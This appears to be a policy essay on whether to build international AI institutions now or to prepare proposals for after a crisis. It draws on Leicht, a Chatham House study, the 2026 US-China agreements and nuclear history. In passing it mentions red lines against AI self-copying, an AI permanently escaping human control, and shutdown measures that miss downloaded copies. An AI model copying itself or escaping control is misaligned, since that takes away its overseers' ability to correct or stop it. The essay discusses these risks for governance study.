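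The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the series of meetings most like Pugwash. Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's most prominent computer scientists, attended the first, held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, shortly before the Bletchley summit. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they proposed agreements on preparing for emergencies, and they met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

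The participants have therefore produced several drafts as public statements, but no government has adopted their red lines as binding rules. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi did affirm that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts had discussed the subject in unofficial talks, but the agreement is weak evidence that those talks had influence, because the United States had already declared this its own policy in 2022.

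Official contact continues, with other subjects on the agenda. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials used talks in July to defend training models on the output of stronger ones, which American agencies regard as large-scale copying when Chinese companies do it to American models. Such disputes make it harder for either side to share safety methods, because the same knowledge may help a competitor.

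The unofficial talks have an advantage that Pugwash lacked at first, because Chinese and Western AI researchers already read each other's papers and often trained at the same universities. It is much less clear whether the Chinese participants can influence their leaders. Some are well connected, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has taken part in talks with Brookings. But the companies that build the models have their own access to both governments, so scientists who ask for restraint must compete with them and the military for influence.

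## Whether to build AI institutions now or prepare for the aftermath of a crisis

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks proposals like the scientists' red lines have little chance for now. He argued in March 2025 that governments will almost never build meaningful international institutions for AI before the technology has caused serious trouble, and that most people working on such institutions should prepare for the aftermath instead. Others think the aftermath may be too late. Much of the dispute is about what governments will agree to before a crisis.

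### Why Leicht expects early institutions to fail

Leicht thinks no major power has much to gain from an agreement that the others could accept. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and controls much of the supply of advanced chips, so it can make any rules it wants on its own. It mostly wants things unrelated to AI from its partners, such as military bases. If China led a plan, the United States would be suspicious of every country that joined. Both powers would also have to show outsiders their training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which they guard more and more closely. Middle powers such as Britain can propose rules, but they know less about AI than the two governments they want to restrain, and their proposals can look like attempts to catch up.

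Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. In its last weeks, the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers, and only the top tier could buy American AI chips freely. India was placed in the second tier, and European Union members were split between tiers. Leicht thinks any government that considered AI vital would have contested its tier, and he saw little sign of this. Some may instead have kept quiet because they thought the next administration might drop the rule, as it did in May 2025.

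Even if governments agreed today, their opinions would change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on product safety. When AI became a political subject, officials were replaced by ministers and heads of government who had other priorities and little reason to respect earlier bargains, and the law almost failed. Leicht expects similar trouble for a treaty whose negotiations start with deepfakes and copyright and end with military advantage. But the AI Act passed in 2024, and the politicians who finished it amended an existing draft instead of starting again. The example supports his point about delay better than his claim that early agreements will hardly matter.

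### Proposals for a late-night summit

Leicht expects international rules on AI to come from many small emergencies. A wave of cyberattacks might frighten several governments at once, a dangerous system might reach a rogue state, or an arms race might become too great a burden on its leaders. Heads of government would then negotiate through the night, helped by a few hastily assembled advisers.

He wants people to write proposals for such a meeting now. Each should cover one narrow problem in the terms used by the officials who handle it, such as labour or security officials. Leaders should be able to adopt one measure without the others, and the proposal should still be useful if few countries join or enforcement is weak. He prefers rough drafts for many possible crises to a polished draft for one, which makes sense when nobody can foresee the crisis. He also wants more effort to inform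 governments that often host or broker negotiations, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India.

Leicht uses the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to show that rivals act once a race has become too expensive. The American plan also suits his argument because it was only a few months old and covered only the largest ships. But the treaty also shows a drawback of narrow agreements. The navies began competing in cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An AI agreement about one kind of model could likewise push developers towards another.

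Leicht's preferred model is the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It dealt with one risk from one country, China and Russia supported it, and Iran mostly complied. Leicht takes the United States' withdrawal in 2018 as a warning that reactive agreements need good preparation. But the deal also relied on earlier work. Negotiators took about twenty months to get there from an interim agreement, and they relied on the IAEA, by then 58 years old, to check that Iran kept its promises. Leicht thinks governments can't yet build that kind of institution for AI.

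The Treaty of Versailles is his example of a settlement that leaders made in anger. They ignored expert advice and punished Germany, and he partly blames the treaty for the collapse of German democracy. Historians disagree about how much it contributed. The case also complicates the argument for keeping proposals ready. President Wilson had put about 150 academics to work on the peace in 1917, more than a year before the armistice. Their advice influenced some of the new borders but did little to soften the terms on reparations.

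### What Chatham House would prepare

In a Chatham House study published in March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues accept most of Leicht's diagnosis. They too think that rivalry between the US and China has blocked a comprehensive agreement, that governments disagree about AI's importance, and that proposals should be modular. But they list many more preparations than he does.

| What to prepare | How governments would use it | A likely difficulty |
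|---|---|---|
| Draft treaties with red lines | Negotiators settle the scope and main duties early; crossing a red line triggers an agreed response | Governments may put off the real disputes |
| Safety institutes with crisis mandates | Institutes advise leaders and send experts to help allies | A new administration can redirect an institute |
| Technical means of intervention | Developers build in ways to block a dangerous output or shut down a system | Shutdowns do not reach copies that users have downloaded |
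| Back-channels | Officials and experts contact their counterparts directly | A warning helps only if the recipient believes it |
| Information-sharing with companies | Developers alert governments through trusted emergency channels | Companies risk punishment for reporting their own failures |

Leicht's drafts could sit in a think tank until somebody needs them. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments themselves to agree in advance on a treaty's scope, main obligations and language, and to leave enforcement and cost-sharing for later. Governments that can't cooperate on AI seem unlikely to agree to this much. They might do so because a dormant text requires little of them, but then the text may avoid everything that matters. The League of Nations commission's draft, for example, left most of the numbers blank.

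The study also goes further on domestic powers. It recommends that governments define in advance the conditions for using emergency powers, such as demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting a model, and that courts limit their use. The improvised restrictions on Mythos in June 2026 make this recommendation look sensible, and the Patriot Act is a reason to take the courts' role seriously.

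Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish a circuit breaker, which interrupts a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, from a kill switch, which stops the whole system. They think binding global rules on these measures are decades away, so they ask developers to install both voluntarily. The Financial Stability Board and UN offices could also write their own protocols for AI emergencies without waiting for a treaty.

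### Two agreements of 2026

Back-channels have made the quickest progress. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump was reluctant to add new restrictions that might cause the United States to lose its lead. In mid-September, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

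This partly supports Leicht's view. He expected Washington to prefer bilateral deals, and this one came after a summer of alarming incidents. But the two governments agreed on the channel before any AI crisis between them, whereas Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. A channel that nobody has used is still a weak safeguard. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments also need to make a habit of talking.

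China has meanwhile founded the kind of institution that Leicht thought very likely to fail. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding members, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed in Shanghai in July. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Brazil and ten African countries. The United States did not join. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* contrasts the new body with the American approach, which relies on presidential power and companies' own proposals, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". It is too early to tell whether the organisation will restrain anyone. Its declared aim, to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, commits its members to very little. It could still become useful, as the IAEA did after a slow start,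 but the IAEA had both superpowers as members.

### The case for building now

Preparing for the aftermath of a crisis is useful only if people can still act afterward. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or helped someone release an engineered plague, there might be nobody left to do so. We can't estimate this risk from history, because historians can only study crises that people survived. Preparation would still be useful if the risk were moderate. If one in ten first crises were unrecoverable, proposals drafted for the aftermath would keep about nine-tenths of their value. But the unrecoverable crises could account for most of the expected harm, and only earlier action could reduce that harm.

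Some smaller losses are permanent too. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, notes that nobody can recall model weights after their release. He also cites the economist Steven Callander, who describes regulating a new industry as a race. Policymakers need time to learn, but the industry gains political power in the meantime, so the chance to regulate it well shrinks the longer policymakers wait. But Wallsten also warns that premature rules can push investment in directions that are hard to reverse.

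Competence also takes time to build. Seismologists spent two decades working on the data exchange that the 1996 test ban needed, and a frightened government could not have gained that experience in a month. Safety researchers also can't count on a pause just before the danger arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the leading AI developer would have rivals close behind it and little time for last-minute safety work.

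### Acting without the great powers

A coalition of smaller states could start building AI institutions without waiting for the United States or China. Wan and colleagues want countries that worry about autonomous weapons to copy the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which had a fixed deadline and allowed decisions by vote. The existing UN talks on autonomous weapons require consensus, so the states developing these weapons can block any rule.

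Wan and colleagues say that the cluster munitions ban has damaged the reputation of countries that use these weapons. The evidence for the ban's influence is mixed. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions openly, the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025.

The Oslo Process also followed a crisis. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel scattered huge numbers of bomblets, many of which failed to explode at the time and killed civilians later. Norway launched the talks the following February. The organisers could also copy a procedure from the 1997 ban on landmines. The case is therefore better evidence of what a coalition can do with both preparation and a focusing event than of what it can do without either.

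The method suits some AI problems better than others. A country can give up autonomous weapons itself, and its example may embarrass others. But countries that build no leading AI models can't limit them by signing a treaty among themselves. They would need leverage over the countries that do, which a few have. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

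### A research body modelled on RAND

Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, thinks AI governance lacks the concepts that either approach would need. The phrase "AI safety" alone has at least four meanings, which range from making a system pursue its designers' goals to building institutions. American strategists faced a similar confusion in the late 1940s. Over about fifteen years, RAND and the researchers around it worked out ideas such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack.

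Wallsten proposes an institute of fourteen resident scholars with a budget of about $12 million a year. They would build models of competition between developers, check whether companies' safety frameworks change what the companies do, and investigate failures. They would not need access to the AI systems, because they would study the incentives of companies and governments. To protect the institute from the fate of government bodies and university centres, he would give it its own board, a permanent endowment that donors could not withdraw, and a location far from any capital city. If its work had not informed any decision after five years, he would redesign it or close it.

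Wallsten acknowledges that RAND's analysts assumed people behave rationally, which contributed to serious misjudgements in Vietnam. Their game theory mostly dealt with two players, whereas AI involves dozens of governments and thousands of companies. He also admits that the same ideas might have emerged without RAND.

The institute's distance from politicians could be a mistake. RAND worked for the air force, and the arms controllers of 1960 gained influence largely because some of them joined Kennedy's government. Scholars who avoid the capital may keep their independence but have no one to advise leaders when they make decisions. Timing is a larger problem, since Wallsten expects the basic research to take a decade or more and serious AI incidents have already begun. He replies that when a technology outpaces every specific rule, the ability to evaluate and adapt is the only lasting investment.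 At $12 million a year, the institute could be worth funding even if it didn't help in the next crisis.

### Whether nuclear history transfers

Much of the case for preparation rests on nuclear examples, which may be poor guides because AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. She accepts many of the differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which failures to avoid, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Her review covers only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it probably overrepresents people who favour the comparison. She also counts finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a lesson, so hardly any difference could make the comparison useless by her standard.

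Private companies build the leading AI models, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. This difference mainly weakens the claim that people gain useful competence and relationships by founding organisations. An official may know her Chinese counterpart well and still not know what a company in her own country is about to release. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that companies competing for the lead may give too little weight to national interests. Officials therefore need contacts inside the companies too, and the dismissals at OpenAI suggest that such contacts can easily be lost.

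The main objection to the claim that people reuse failed proposals is that AI changes quickly. Nuclear weapons changed over decades, so Eisenhower's idea for Open Skies still made some sense in 1992. A draft about AI may describe systems that nobody uses by the time a crisis comes. Congress borrowed California's wording within a year, which is encouraging, but nobody has yet tried to revive a ten-year-old AI bill. Rules on reporting accidents will probably stay useful longer than rules that identify dangerous models by the computing power used in training, because developers keep learning to build more capable models with less computing power.

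Verification is also harder for AI. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can distinguish a harmful AI model from a harmless one in this way. This weakens the claim that a crisis leads people to act on existing drafts, because fear of a rival's system does not give a government a way to check it.

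The same difficulty makes early technical work more valuable. Mauricio Baker, whose research Hatz reviews, argues that verification could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear arms. Agreements would need to focus on things inspectors can check, such as chips, and researchers would need to develop the methods in advance. Even then, chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does little about model weights that a company has already released.

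Several critics in Hatz's review also say that AI has had no Hiroshima to unite opinion about the danger. This too weakens the claim that a crisis leads to action, because a string of disputed incidents may never become a focusing event. But the contrast with Hiroshima is smaller than it looks, since Hiroshima alarmed the whole world and led to no agreement, while the much less dramatic AI incidents of 2026 led to new American reporting rules within months.

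People who take the nuclear comparison seriously still disagree about timing. A paper from the Hoover Institution draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for moving quickly to détente based on AI arms control. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits and suggest starting with measures that make each side's military use of AI more transparent. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is one such modest measure.

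### Preparing for a crisis or preventing one

Planning for the aftermath of a disaster can take effort away from preventing it. Few people work on international AI agreements, so drafting a post-crisis treaty leaves them less time for safety rules. Politicians can also use a response plan as an excuse to wait. And if advocates' drafts need a crisis to be adopted, others may suspect them of exaggerating every incident.

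Wilkinson and colleagues answer that their approach is "explicitly second-best". They would prefer governments to agree before a crisis, but they recommend preparing for one because they think such an agreement is out of reach. Their doubt is plausible for a binding treaty between the United States and China, but much less so for domestic laws, since California passed SB 53 without a disaster. Leicht himself, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, expects serious American legislation in 2027 because both parties will have learned from the midterm elections how much voters care about AI.

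A better answer to the objection is that much of the work helps both to prevent a crisis and to prepare for its aftermath. Specialists who can recognise a dangerous model before its release can also explain to ministers what went wrong afterwards, and a trusted channel may stop an accident from turning into a confrontation. But a draft treaty for the aftermath of a cyberattack does nothing to stop the attack. The objection is therefore stronger against Leicht, who would move most international work to the aftermath, than against Chatham House, whose institutes, monitoring and emergency contacts would be useful even if no crisis came.
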